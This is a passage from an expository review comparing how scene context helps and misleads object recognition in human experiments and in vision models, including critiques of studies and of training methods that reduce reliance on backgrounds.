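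The d′ score should correct for this, because someone who guesses "yes" more often also makes more false alarms. But the correction works only if the false alarms come from the same kind of trial as the hits. Biederman and colleagues combined all the trials in which the named object was absent, though the name suited the scene in only 70% of them.

The table shows how combining them can create an advantage. The hit rates are close to the real averages, but the separate false alarm rates are invented:

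| | Object fits the scene | Object doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 75% | 55% |
| False alarm rate for names of this kind | 23% | 10% |
| d′ using the combined false alarm rate of 19% | 1.55 | 1.00 |
| d′ using the separate false alarm rates | 1.41 | 1.41 |

In the original calculation, which uses a combined false alarm rate, people seem to see objects that fit the scene much better. This advantage disappears with separate false alarm rates, because people's greater readiness to say "yes" to fitting objects accounts for it. Hollingworth and Henderson found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment.

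They then used a forced-choice design, which removes any benefit from guessing what fits the scene. People saw a picture briefly, without being given an object's name beforehand, and then chose which of two objects had been in it. Either both objects fitted the scene or neither did. For a farm, the choices might be a chicken and a pig. Someone who had recognised only the farm would be right half the time, whether or not the choices belonged there. If fitting scenes help people to see objects, accuracy should still be higher when both choices fit.

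In one of Hollingworth and Henderson's experiments, the scene made no difference to how well people recognised objects, and in another, people did better with objects that didn't fit the scene. Hollingworth and Henderson concluded that people recognise objects independently of what they know about the scene, and that context affects only the decision about what to answer. Psychologists call this the functional isolation model.

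A person who guesses "no" because hydrants don't belong in kitchens has still missed the hydrant. But if context affects only uncertain guesses, it should cause few errors once the person has had a proper look.

### Replies to the guessing objection

Davenport argues that the forced-choice experiments may have been too insensitive to show the effect. Someone who has seen only something like a bird can choose "chicken" over "pig" without recognising a chicken. Hollingworth and Henderson also showed the same objects and scenes many times, which could have weakened any effect of surprise. When a picture contained an object that didn't fit the scene, they always asked about that object, whereas they could ask about any of several objects that did fit. People could therefore have learned to concentrate on whatever looked odd.

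Some later work did find an advantage for objects that fit their scene. *The roles of scene priming and location priming in object-scene consistency effects* (2014) reported that people recognised these objects faster and more accurately than objects that did not fit.

Guessing is also a problem when people name objects freely. To correct for this, Davenport and Potter subtracted one correct answer from a person's score for fitting pictures whenever that person named the expected object in an unfitting one. Yao objects that people could still have benefited from expectations. For example, someone who had seen a football player earlier might answer "football player" when a football field appeared. But each object appeared only once, so if the player had already appeared elsewhere, the field would contain a different object, and Davenport and Potter would count the wrong answer as a guess.

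Guesses that combine the scene with a partial view of the object are harder to rule out. Someone might glimpse a white blob in an Arctic landscape and work out that it was probably an igloo. Davenport tested this by showing the object and the scene one after the other, each for 80 milliseconds and half a second apart. She argued that if people were reasoning afterwards, they should still be able to combine the two. Sixteen people named 64% of objects correctly when the scene fitted and 63% when it didn't. When another 16 people saw each object and scene together in one picture, they again named more objects correctly when the scene fitted.

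Davenport concludes that context affects perception itself. In her account, the visual system needs less evidence to settle on a likely object than on an unlikely one, the same principle as in the kennel calculation. Her experiment supports this but isn't decisive, because people may find it harder to reason about a faint blob after a mask and a second picture have interrupted them. Palmer did find an effect when the scene came first, although people had two seconds to look at it. *Reciprocal semantic predictions drive categorization of scene contexts and objects* (2020) also reports that scenes and objects affect each other's recognition even when they are separate.

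Yao tried to rule out guessing with a method from research on reading. People can tell D from K more easily at the end of WORD and WORK than at the end of a meaningless string, even though both letters complete a word. Yao showed students a computer or a printer, which both belong in an office, against a background of either an office or a city. The object appeared for about 22 milliseconds, and the students were asked which of the two they had seen.

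Among 18 students, neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the two backgrounds. A′, another measure of sensitivity, was higher with the office background, but the difference only just reached significance. Some of the office photographs also contained computers or printers, and one student admitted looking only for a patch of blue that identified the computer's screen. Yao interprets the experiment as evidence that context improves perception, but the evidence is weak.

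Psychologists still discuss the failed replications. In *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects*, Markov and Võ (2025) describe them before turning to a newer question, whether a fitting scene also helps people represent an object's state, such as open or closed. According to the title, it does. There is now fairly good evidence that people name briefly shown objects more accurately in fitting scenes, but how much of this comes from better perception remains uncertain.

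### Blurred objects, clear objects and time to look

Context should matter most when the object provides little evidence. In the kennel calculation, the surroundings multiplied the odds of a dog by 18 at the kennel and by 0.105 on the beach. If an object is so blurred that its appearance only doubles the odds, the probability that it is a dog is 97% at the kennel and 17% on the beach. If it is so clear that its appearance multiplies the odds by 1,000, the probability is at least 99% in both places.

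Davenport suggests that this is how context helps people recognise objects that are far away or otherwise hard to see. But even a clear object can be harder to recognise if the glimpse is short enough. In the 1982 experiment, people missed small objects and those far from the centre more often, but an unusual setting also made them miss more large objects and more objects they were looking directly at. Davenport and Potter's objects were prominent too, and the wrong background still lowered accuracy by 14 points.

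Poor early information can also have a lasting effect. Biederman and colleagues describe a 1964 experiment by Bruner and Potter in which people tried to identify blurred pictures as they slowly came into focus. People who started with a very blurred picture needed a sharper image to identify it than people who started with a moderately blurred one. A wrong first impression may take time to correct, and a misleading scene could create one. However, the experiment didn't vary the scene, so it doesn't test this directly.

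When Yao switched to computer-drawn objects, 22 milliseconds was often too short for students to see them, but at about 34 milliseconds many got nearly everything right. The students only had to choose between two objects, which is much easier than naming an object freely. Yao then left the objects on the screen until the student answered and looked for an effect on response time instead of accuracy.

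People in eye-movement studies also have time to look. Davenport describes three in which people examined drawings of scenes, such as a farm with either a tractor or an octopus, for a later memory test. They looked longer at the objects that didn't belong. They may have needed more time to recognise an octopus on a farm, but they may also have found it more interesting or needed longer to make sense of it. These studies therefore don't show that people made more mistakes.

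Before the 1982 experiment, two judges rated how strongly each object in the pictures broke each relation. Their ratings of whether an object was improbable in its scene correlated at 0.95. They could hardly have agreed so closely that a hydrant didn't belong in a kitchen without recognising the hydrant, but this is limited evidence that people identify out-of-place objects accurately, because there were only two judges and the researchers had chosen pictures in which the oddity was obvious.

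None of these results shows how often people misname one large, clear object in the wrong scene when they can take as long as they like. The error rate is probably very low, but the 11-point and 14-point losses can't be used to estimate it, because both come from glimpses of 150 milliseconds or less. How much the wrong scene would slow people down is equally uncertain. In the 1982 experiment, correct answers took 31 milliseconds longer when the object broke a relation, but those people also had only a glimpse.

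## People and models compared on the same images

The error rates given so far for people and models come from different pictures and tasks. People mostly saw the pictures for only 80 to 150 milliseconds, while models had no time limit, so we can't conclude much from comparing the rates. A few studies have tested both on the same pictures, or at least on pictures from the same collection.

### Objects and backgrounds on their own

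Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, made two sets of images from ImageNet photographs. They cropped each photograph to the box around the object for one set, and painted that box black for the other. They trained a separate copy of AlexNet, an early deep network, on each set. Choosing among ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes, the network trained on backgrounds named the missing object correctly 14.4% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

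Few people know 1,000 classes, so the researchers merged them into 127 for the comparison with people. Volunteers who knew these classes made five guesses for each picture, which took them about two minutes:

| Picture | AlexNet, first guess | People, first guess | AlexNet, any of five | People, any of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object only | 75.3% | 81.3% | 93.9% | 95.8% |
| Background only | 41.7% | 18.4% | 73.8% | 39.8% |

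People scored 6 points higher than the network on objects, but the network scored more than twice as high as people on backgrounds. Zhu and colleagues conclude that networks rely more on context than people do.

But the background network had trained on 289,031 pictures with a black box in place of the object, and the volunteers had presumably never practised on any. A network trained on ordinary photographs would be a better match for the models in the earlier experiments. In the 1,000-class version, such a network was right for only 3.8% of the backgrounds, about a quarter as often as the background network. The paper gives no 127-class score for the ordinary network. If it were again right about a quarter as often, it would score about 11%, below the 18% for people. The experiment therefore shows how much a network can learn from backgrounds alone, but not how much an ordinary network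 relies on them.

The network was also scored on 50,000 pictures, while people saw 256, about two from each of the 127 classes. If some of the merged classes were much larger than others, the network could have improved its score by favouring them, which would have helped people less.

People's first guess was wrong for almost one object picture in five, even though they had two minutes for each and there was no misleading scene. Most of these errors were probably about which label was expected, because the right one was nearly always among their five guesses.

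The more recent *Improving action classification with brain-inspired deep networks* (2025) made a similar comparison with actions instead of objects. People recognised an action from the body alone, the background alone, or both. Their accuracy stayed high when either was missing, but fell less without the background than without the body. Networks trained on whole frames had a very different pattern of scores. The study suggests that these networks learn the background faster because the body covers little of the picture. This fits the finding that networks favour features that take up more space. The same difference may not exist for objects, because a swimming pool is a stronger clue to what someone is doing than a garden is to which animal is in it.

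### Cropping the photographs in ObjectNet

ObjectNet is a collection of 50,000 photographs of everyday objects. Paid workers took them from different angles, with varied backgrounds and object rotations. Barbu and colleagues, who created the collection, reported in 2019 that classifiers scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet, while people scored about 95%.

These figures suggest that people are far better at recognising objects in unusual settings. But Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, points out that people and classifiers had different tasks. People named objects in the scene, whereas a classifier had to choose the one object the label referred to. If a photograph labelled "banana" shows a banana on a desk beside a keyboard, "keyboard" is a correct answer for a person but a mistake for a classifier.

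To reduce this problem, Borji drew a box around the labelled object in 18,574 photographs and tested six classifiers on the cropped pictures. Their accuracy was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than on the full photographs. For bananas, it rose from 26.9% to 70.3%. Accuracy was still far below that on ImageNet, so clutter and background explain only part of the difficulty.

We can't tell how much of the gain came from removing misleading backgrounds, because cropping also enlarges the target and removes other objects that the classifier might correctly label. Borji tried to separate some of these effects by training three copies of a ResNet-18 classifier on COCO photographs of ten kinds of object. One copy trained on full pictures, one on crops, and one on objects cut out along their outline and placed on a dark background. Tested on the same kind of picture they had trained on, they scored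 66.9%, 78.0% and 80.3%. Cropping gained 11.1 points, but it also enlarged the object. Removing the remaining background gained only 2.3 more points, or about seven of the 300 test pictures, which could be chance.

Borji also describes many ObjectNet pictures as hard for people. Some objects are in dim light or mostly hidden by a hand, and a container of pet food is recognisable only from the writing on it. Pictures that a classifier got wrong with high confidence tended to look harder to a person. Borji judged this by looking through the photographs and did not test any participants. The examples also provide little evidence about misleading backgrounds, since a shovel that is mostly out of sight would be hard to recognise against any background.

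### Changing the context during a glimpse

Gabriel Kreiman's laboratory at Harvard ran the most detailed comparisons of how context affects people and models. In *Putting visual object recognition in context*, Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2020) used 2,259 COCO photographs with objects from 55 categories. They ran ten online experiments, each with 80 people. In most of the experiments, people saw a box marking the object's location for one second, then the picture for 200 milliseconds, and typed one word to name the object. An answer counted as correct if it matched any answer from a separate group who saw the full photograph with no time limit.

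The researchers also tested CATNet, their own network, which processes the object and its surroundings in two separate streams. They trained it only on ordinary COCO photographs and then changed the context in the test pictures:

- **Removed:** with only the contents of the box visible, people named 14% of the smallest objects and 67% of the largest. Restoring the full scene made them 4.7 times as accurate on the smallest and 1.1 times as accurate on the largest. For CATNet, the corresponding figures were 2.5 and 1.05.
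- **Blurred:** mild blurring of the surroundings made no difference to people, but strong blurring removed the whole benefit of context. Blurring the object instead did more harm, except when the object was very small.
- **Scrambled:** cutting the picture into four pieces and rearranging them had no effect on people as long as the object stayed in place. Cutting it into 16 or 64 pieces lowered their accuracy. CATNet's accuracy fell only with 64.
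- **Reduced to texture:** a background with the same colours and small patterns but no recognisable scene didn't help people, and made them slightly worse than having no background.

In another experiment, the researchers showed the scene before the object, and seeing the scene for as little as 25 milliseconds helped people recognise the object. Davenport found no such benefit when the scene came half a second earlier, perhaps because the gap was longer or because her objects were easier to recognise without the scene.

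They also pasted objects into other photographs. A congruent photograph originally contained an object of the same class, and an incongruent one contained an object of another class. Both conditions involve pasting, as in the background-gap experiment on classifiers, so the difference in results mostly reflects the scene.

Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *When Pigs Fly*, reused these pictures and the human scores to test more models. They included Faster R-CNN and a new network called CRTNet, which combines a guess based on the object with one based on object and scene together. The table shows the change in accuracy from congruent to incongruent pictures. Object size is in degrees of visual angle. An object of 8 degrees was about 250 pixels across in a picture 1,280 pixels wide:

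| Object size | People | Faster R-CNN | CATNet | CRTNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 degree | 18.8% → 5.9% | 10.9% → 5.9% | 29.2% → 3.6% | 43.9% → 10.6% |
| About 2 degrees | 48.6% → 22.3% | 27.3% → 20.1% | 46.5% → 10.9% | 81.4% → 41.2% |
| About 4 degrees | 66.0% → 38.8% | 53.2% → 39.0% | 71.2% → 24.5% | 87.3% → 51.1% |
| About 8 degrees | 70.7% → 59.0% | 64.3% → 55.0% | 78.9% → 47.6% | 87.7% → 66.4% |

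An incongruent scene lowered people's scores at every object size. For the largest objects, they scored 12 points lower than with a congruent scene, and 18 points lower than the 77.4% they scored when only the contents of the box were visible.

Faster R-CNN lost less accuracy than people did at every object size, although the difference is well within the margin of error for the largest objects. CATNet and CRTNet lost more than people, which makes sense because they were designed to use context. How much a network loses depends heavily on its design, so these results don't show that people generally resist misleading scenes better than networks do.

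However, the researchers had changed Faster R-CNN for this test by giving it the object's true box. ContextShift found that unfamiliar scenes hurt detectors' performance mostly by leaving them without a usable box. That couldn't happen here, so Faster R-CNN's performance may have dropped less than it would in ordinary use.

### Floating mugs and microwaves in bathrooms

An object pasted into the wrong scene may also be the wrong size or have nothing under it. To separate these effects, Bomatter and colleagues built 15,773 pictures of indoor scenes in a 3D simulator, which also avoids cut-out edges. They lifted objects 25 centimetres into the air, put them in unlikely places, did both, or made them two to four times larger. In other versions, they made the background plain grey or noisy. About 400 people viewed pictures for 200 milliseconds each and typed what the marked object was.

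Normal surroundings helped people recognise objects, especially small ones, and every kind of oddity lowered their accuracy. Accuracy dropped sharply when objects floated in unlikely places, and for small objects it fell well below the level with no surroundings at all. Enlarging an object also lowered accuracy, although larger objects are normally easier to recognise.

CRTNet was less accurate than people on these pictures, but its accuracy rose and fell in a similar way across 12 combinations of context and object size. Its correlation with human accuracy was 0.89, compared with 0.73 for Faster R-CNN and 0.36 for CATNet. The researchers take this as a sign that CRTNet's use of context resembles people's. The correlation is poor evidence for that, because a version of CRTNet that used only the cropped object also had a correlation of 0.89. Much of the correlation may come from small objects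 being harder for both people and models.

### Giant toothbrushes

In at least one kind of search, people make errors that detectors seem to avoid. In *Humans, but Not Deep Neural Networks, Often Miss Giant Targets in Scenes* (2017), Eckstein, Koehler and colleagues asked 60 students to look for a named object, such as a toothbrush in a bathroom, in computer-generated scenes. The students had one second per scene and could move their eyes. Half the scenes contained the object, and in a third of those it was three or four times too large for its surroundings.

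The students missed the giant objects 13 percentage points more often than the normal ones, and their d′ fell from 2.09 to 1.68. Even when their gaze landed on or very near the object, they missed 24% of the giant ones and 12% of the normal ones, so a failure to look doesn't explain the difference. Neither does the object's size on the screen, since they found nearly every object when the researchers enlarged the whole scene along with it. Bad drawing doesn't explain it either, because among the 30 objects that most people could name on a plain grey background, the students missed 29% of the giant ones and 16% of the normal ones.

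The researchers then ran Faster R-CNN, R-FCN and YOLO on 12 of the same pictures and 31 new ones. None of the detectors gave the giant objects a lower probability than the normal-sized ones.

This part of the study is weaker. It compares two different measures, the detectors' average probabilities and the share of objects that people found. A giant toothbrush also covers many more pixels than a normal one, which could raise a detector's score enough to hide a penalty for the odd size. The enlarged scenes would have helped to check this, but the study compares people with detectors only on normal and giant objects.

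Eckstein and colleagues argue that people miss giant objects because of a strategy that usually works. Real toothbrushes are never as big as a sink, so ignoring anything that large helps a person avoid mistaking a broom for a toothbrush. Faster R-CNN made this kind of mistake in one of their photographs, giving a computer keyboard near someone's hand a 0.5 probability of being a mobile phone. When 60 other people saw this photograph and four like it for one second, they rarely made the same error. But the researchers had picked these five photographs because Faster R-CNN failed on them, so the photographs illustrate the argument but don't show how common such mistakes are for people or the model.

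People also adapted. The difference between giant and normal objects shrank in the last seven of the 42 trials, perhaps because the students had realised that some objects were the wrong size. An ordinary detector doesn't change between pictures unless someone retrains it. In a later talk, *Visual Search*, Eckstein (2020) reported that YOLOv3 did worse when an object was too small for its scene, but still not when it was too large. The drop for small objects is hard to interpret because they also take up fewer pixels.

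### What makes a comparison fair

Bomatter and colleagues think a completely fair comparison is nearly impossible because people have decades of visual experience. They therefore focus on how much the performance of people and models changes with context, rather than on which scores higher. This helps, but the size of the change still depends on the test conditions.

Viewing time is one of these conditions. In a 200-millisecond glimpse, a person sees sharply only near the spot they are looking at. A typical detector processes the whole image at the same resolution and has no equivalent of a limit on viewing time. Zhang and colleagues matched 25 milliseconds of viewing to one processing step in CATNet, but this choice is arbitrary. It is better to choose a viewing time that suits the purpose of the comparison. A second or less is reasonable for a driver who has to notice a pedestrian, while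 a person sorting holiday photographs can look for as long as necessary.

People and models also need the same list of possible answers. In the Harvard experiments, people could type any word, while the models chose from the categories they had learned, 55 of them in the COCO test. A person who types "container" for a cup gets no credit, but a model without that option may pick "cup" from a vague shape. This difference could explain why CRTNet beat people in most of the pasted pictures. Giving people the list would fix this, but it would also make it easier for them to guess from the scene. Another solution is to use only objects that people name consistently. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025), a study of how people and models recognise fragmented objects, kept 12 categories for which at least 90% of people in a pilot test gave the same name without being shown a list.

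The pictures should also be new to the model. A network that has trained on a test photograph may recognise the photograph rather than the object in it. Even when the photographs are new, training and test pictures from the same collection tend to be composed in similar ways, which gives the model practice that people don't have. For this reason, ObjectNet's licence forbids training on it. Models trained on large collections from the web are harder to check, because their training data may include well-known test pictures.

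If researchers choose pictures because either people or a model failed on them, the other side will nearly always look better. The five photographs in which Faster R-CNN saw phones and other absent objects made people look better. *Ultra-rapid object categorization in real-world scenes with top-down manipulations* instead examined the five pictures that people recognised least often in very brief views, and Faster R-CNN got all five right. In a fair test, researchers have to choose the pictures before anyone has seen the results.

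### Are people immune in simple scenes?

Borji's paper claims that people, unlike models, use context when it helps and discard it when it causes ambiguity. The experiments contradict this claim if it means that a misleading background never affects people. When people saw an image for 200 milliseconds, the wrong scene lowered their accuracy by 12 points even for the largest objects, although a box had already shown them where to look.

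People still make errors when they have a full second to look. The scores from the toothbrush experiment imply that students also reported the named object in roughly one in ten scenes that didn't contain it. The object would normally be found in such scenes, so the background may have prompted some of these reports, as an empty kennel might prompt a model to report a dog. But the students were searching cluttered rooms under time pressure, and they knew that half the scenes contained the object. A photo of a single large dog on an empty beach would require much less searching.

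None of these comparisons gave people unlimited time to identify one large, clear object against the wrong background, so they leave the same gap as the experiments on people alone. Many tests of models use people's labels for unusual photographs as the correct answers, which assumes that people would make almost no mistakes under those conditions. That assumption is reasonable but untested in these studies, and the two-minute test with ImageNet objects shows that even careful people can disagree with the official label when there is no background.

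People may depend less on context than models do because of how they learned objects and their surroundings. *Machine vision benefits from human contextual expectations* suggests that people can learn the two separately because they often see the same place with and without the object. A dog's owner sees its kennel empty every day, but photographers rarely take pictures of an empty kennel. This explanation is plausible but doesn't establish how large the human advantage is. The paper notes that people scored 93% at quickly detecting cars or people, while AlexNet and Faster R-CNN scored between 77% and 88%. However, the human figure comes from a separate study, and ordinary street scenes don't test what happens when the background is misleading.

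We also can't assume that models do badly in simple scenes. In Li's experiment, the background hardly affected how well classifiers recognised large dogs, so people could not have been affected much less. Newer models still respond to the background when the object is a bird. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) pasted birds onto land and water scenes and tested the image encoders of several vision-language models. Moving a bird from its usual type of background to the other lowered accuracy in all 12 comparisons. But for the three encoders with detailed results, swapping one scene for another of the same type changed the scores 60% to 72% as much as changing the type did, so much of the effect came from the particular scene. Without people's answers for the same birds, we can't tell whether a person would have found some of them difficult too.

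The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could photograph a few dozen familiar objects, each filling a good part of the picture, against a usual background, an unusual one and a plain one. Some pictures would show only the usual background. People and models would choose from the same short list, including "none of these", and people would have no time limit. If people were right nearly every time, their response times could still show whether the unusual background slowed them down.

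## Training changes that reduce reliance on background

Most of the experiments so far changed the pictures but not the model. Researchers can also test a background cue by changing the training. If a detector misses fewer dogs on beaches once its training no longer associates dogs with kennels, that association probably helped cause the misses. This holds only if the new training changes nothing else that matters, but most remedies also add images, labels or information about where the objects are.

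Remedies can have a cost too, since a model that ignores a useful cue may do worse on ordinary photographs.

### Adding altered photographs

A simple way to weaken the link is to add training pictures that show objects in other places. Zlotnikov and colleagues, who built the ContextShift benchmark, tried this with YOLO26M. They trained nine copies of the detector on COCO's 118,000 training photographs. One copy got nothing else, and each of the others also got about 11,000 photographs altered in one particular way. These are most of the results on 990 ordinary photographs that the researchers had kept out of training:

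| Added photographs | AP | Misses per image | Change in number of boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.877 | 0.123 | – |
| Object on a new background | 0.899 | 0.101 | +36.1% |
| Object shrunk | 0.903 | 0.097 | +22.3% |
| Object enlarged | 0.888 | 0.112 | +26.1% |
| Object rotated | 0.899 | 0.101 | +29.2% |
| Object moved | 0.900 | 0.100 | +23.3% |
| Solid colour background | 0.895 | 0.105 | +21.9% |
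| Blurry noise background | 0.904 | 0.096 | +23.0% |

The paper's main text covers the five edits that don't use artificial backgrounds, and reports that AP rose by 1.1 to 2.6 points and misses fell by 8.9% to 21.1%. But these look like the same result expressed in two ways, because AP and misses per image add up to exactly 1 in every row. COCO's validation photographs also average more than seven labelled objects each, so 0.123 misses per image would mean the detector missed less than 2% of them, which is hard to believe. The modest rise in AP is probably the better guide to the improvement.

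The retrained copies also returned 22% to 36% more boxes, far more than the newly found objects seem to account for. Some of the extra boxes may be false positives, which the results for ordinary photographs leave out.

Zlotnikov and colleagues argue that the gains must come from the edits, because repeating training images tends to make a detector worse. However, they didn't train a copy with 11,000 repeated or additional ordinary photographs, so this is an assumption. In the table, shrinking an object within its own scene helped about as much as giving it a new background, although shrinking does much less to separate the object from the scene. This gives some reason to suspect that more varied training helps in general.

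On photographs with swapped backgrounds, the copy trained without added photographs kept 34.6% of its AP, and the copy trained on swapped backgrounds kept 38.5%. The copies trained on other edits kept between 34.8% and 35.8%, so extra variety alone doesn't explain the gain from swapping backgrounds. Training on swapped backgrounds recovered only about 6% of the lost AP, whereas training on rotated objects raised the share of AP kept on rotated objects from 59.4% to 82.3%.

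The paper also reports that training on swapped backgrounds improved performance on other kinds of edit by 11.3 points. However, this figure compares the retrained model's average over four kinds of edit with the original model's average over five. The fifth is swapped backgrounds, on which the original model did worst. If both averages cover the same four kinds, the gain is about 0.7 points.

The choice of new backgrounds may also matter. Zlotnikov and colleagues cite *Modeling visual context is key to augmenting object detection datasets* (Dvornik, Mairal and Schmid, 2018), which found that badly matched objects and backgrounds lower performance. If so, pasting dogs into random scenes could weaken a harmful association but also teach the detector something false about where dogs appear. The ContextShift retraining used backgrounds with a range of compatibility scores, so its results can't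 show which kind helped. Training one copy of the detector on compatible scenes and another on incompatible ones would show this.

### Separating object and background inside the network

Other researchers have changed the model instead of the photographs. In *Don't judge an object by its context*, Singh and colleagues (2020) tried to separate what a model learns about a class from what it learns about the objects that usually appear with that class. A more recent method separates the object from the background pixel by pixel.

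Many convolutional networks contain pooling layers, which shrink a feature map by replacing each small block of values with a single value. Max pooling keeps the largest value in the block. At the edge of a car, the largest value may come from the road, so later layers receive a mixture of car and road. Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2025), in *Mitigating Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection using Mask Pooling*, suggest that this is a source of background influence. Their alternative uses a mask, which marks every pixel that belongs to an object. For each block of 3 by 3 values:

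pooled value = average of the object values, if they are in the majority; otherwise, average of the background values

If five of the nine values lie on the car, the layer averages those five and discards the four from the road.

They trained detectors on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs, and tested them on Cityscapes and on KITTI, a collection of driving images from Karlsruhe. They also cut the objects out of both collections and pasted them onto random backgrounds. These are the AP scores, averaged over the classes, at an IoU of 0.5:

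| Network | Cityscapes | Cityscapes, random backgrounds | KITTI | KITTI, random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65.4 | 43.1 | 44.7 | 31.3 |
| ResNet-50 with Mask Pooling | 73.6 | 59.8 | 59.8 | 45.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 39.9 | 9.2 | 24.8 | 10.7 |
| EfficientNet-B0 with Mask Pooling | 54.7 | 43.8 | 50.0 | 37.4 |

Mask Pooling improved every score, including those on ordinary photographs. Random backgrounds lowered the ordinary ResNet-50 detector's score on Cityscapes by 22 points, but lowered the Mask Pooling version's score by only 14.

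The problem is that the detector needs the masks when it is used as well as during training. In these tests, Son and colleagues supplied the true outline of every object, which reveals much of what a detector is supposed to find. The mask for an empty kennel would contain no dog-shaped outline, which alone would suggest that there was no dog.

The EfficientNet results make it more likely that this extra information explains much of the gain. EfficientNet-B0 had no max pooling at that stage for Mask Pooling to replace, yet it improved more than ResNet-50. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving an ordinary detector the same mask as an extra input and leaving its pooling unchanged.

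Small errors in the masks also removed the benefit. Making the masks about 10% too large lowered the ResNet-50 detector's score on Cityscapes from 73.6 to 65.6, almost exactly its score without Mask Pooling. Masks about 10% too small gave 64.0, and errors of about 20% in either direction gave 53.8 or less. A segmentation program could draw the masks automatically, but it would have to be very accurate, and it might rely on background cues itself.

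### Teaching a model to forget an association

For vision-language models, *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* proposes a method called PURGE. It starts by finding likely background cues in much the same way as SpurLens. One version then selects photographs that show the object without its cue, and others that show the cue without the object. Training keeps the answer "yes" likely for the first set and makes it less likely for the second:

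total loss = loss on pictures to remember + λ × loss on pictures to forget

The number λ controls how strongly the model forgets. The training keeps the vision encoder fixed. It adjusts the language model and, in two of the three models tested, the part that connects the language model to the encoder.

In the three tests where the untreated model detected objects that weren't there 56% to 65% of the time, this version did so 19% to 23% of the time. Another version, trained on photographs with the objects masked out, lowered all three rates to between 12% and 16%.

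The training seems to do little harm on ordinary questions. On 4,000 questions from POPE, LLaVA corrected 940 of its wrong answers after the training and got only 12 wrong that it had previously got right. On 2,400 questions from another test, MM-SpuBench, it corrected 464 and lost 18. The losses mostly involved objects that were small, distant, ambiguous or largely hidden, where context should help most.

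However, LLaVA had answered only 72.4% of those POPE questions correctly before the training, and practice with yes-or-no questions about COCO photographs might have helped even if it didn't weaken any background cues. In a test on Waterbirds, a collection of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, CLIP's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background rose from 44.9% to 77.1% with ordinary fine-tuning on the adapted Waterbirds data, and to 79.6% with PURGE. The more important difference was in average accuracy, which fell from 90.8% to 81.3% with ordinary fine-tuning but was 90.9% with PURGE.

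The training photographs also create a new shortcut, because the object appears in every photograph without the cue and in none with it. A model could therefore do well in training by learning that a collar means there is no dog. LLaVA can't simply have reversed the rule, because its accuracy on its worst group rose from 32.0% to 60.1% in a final test that included dogs with collars and pictures with neither. But 60% is still poor for a yes-or-no question. If the worst group was now the dogs with collars, the training had replaced the old background error with a new one.

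### When suppressing one cue strengthens another

Group-based training sorts the training pictures by class and background. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a few dogs on beaches have little effect on it among thousands of dogs at kennels. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss. In the PURGE paper's Waterbirds test, group DRO raised CLIP's accuracy on the worst group from 54.4% with standard training to 73.7%, but lowered average accuracy from 93.5% to 83.3%.

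The method requires a background label for each training picture. Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting (DFR), needs less computation because it retrains only the layer of a trained network that turns features into class scores. But it needs a set of pictures in which the background doesn't predict the class, and finding these usually requires background labels too.

Such labels normally cover one known cue, while real photographs contain many. Li, Evtimov and colleagues tested the effect of two cues in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023). Each picture in their dataset, UrbanCars, has a car in the centre, a street or country scene behind it, and another object on the right. The classifier must label the car as an "urban" type, such as a sedan or hatchback, or a "country" type, such as a truck or van. Urban backgrounds include alleys and crosswalks, and urban objects include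 fire hydrants and stop signs. Country cars usually have a forest or field road behind them and an animal such as a cow or horse beside them.

In training, the background matches the car's class 95% of the time, and so does the companion. The two vary independently within each class:

| Background | Companion | Share of training pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 90.25% |
| Doesn't match | Matches | 4.75% |
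| Matches | Doesn't match | 4.75% |
| Doesn't match | Doesn't match | 0.25% |

The researchers trained ResNet-50 in several ways. The paper reports how far accuracy falls in each group, and subtracting those drops from the accuracy on the usual mix gives this:

| Training | Usual mix | Only background misleads | Only companion misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
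| Group DRO, both cues labelled | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Group DRO, background labelled | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO, companion labelled | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| DFR, both cues labelled | 89.7% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 44.5% |
| DFR, background labelled | 97.4% | 87.6% | 83.8% | 38.5% |
| DFR, companion labelled | 97.4% | 78.3% | 88.8% | 32.5% |

With ordinary training, either misleading cue alone lowers accuracy by 11 to 15 points, but both together lower it by 69. The odds calculation used for the kennel helps explain this. Each cue is right 95% of the time, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the class it suggests by 19. If the background misleads and the companion doesn't, the two cancel out and the answer depends on the car's appearance. If both mislead, the odds are 361 to 1 against the right answer before the car's appearance is taken into account.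 A network doesn't follow this calculation exactly, but its errors have a similar pattern.

Group DRO with background labels made the classifier much better at handling misleading backgrounds, but its accuracy with misleading companions fell from 86% to 69%. Group DRO with companion labels made it better at handling misleading companions but worse with misleading backgrounds. Last-layer retraining had the same problem, though accuracy fell by only about 3 or 4 points.

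The gradient calculation suggests that this happens because, once a network can no longer use the background to reduce its loss, the remaining loss strengthens its reliance on other features, and the companion may be easier to learn than the shape of the car. Suppressing one cue still helped when both were misleading, with group DRO raising accuracy from 28% to about 40%. Such training is therefore still useful, but a good result on the labelled cue can hide a worse result on another.

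Some methods avoid labels by guessing which pictures contain a cue. One of them, EIIL, guesses with a partly trained network, assuming that the network learns the cue before the object. But Li and colleagues found that networks learn different cues at different times, so EIIL's results depend on how long the network has trained. After one pass through the UrbanCars training data, an ordinary network's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the companion object 60.6% of the time. After two passes, both figures were close to 71%. When EIIL used the network from the first pass, accuracy fell by 4.2 points with misleading backgrounds and 24.7 points with misleading companions. When it used the network from the second pass, accuracy fell by 21.5 points with misleading backgrounds and 6.8 points with misleading companions.

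General-purpose augmentation can also increase reliance on the background. CutMix, a common technique that pastes part of one training picture into another, increased the drop caused by misleading backgrounds from 15.3 to 45.0 points.

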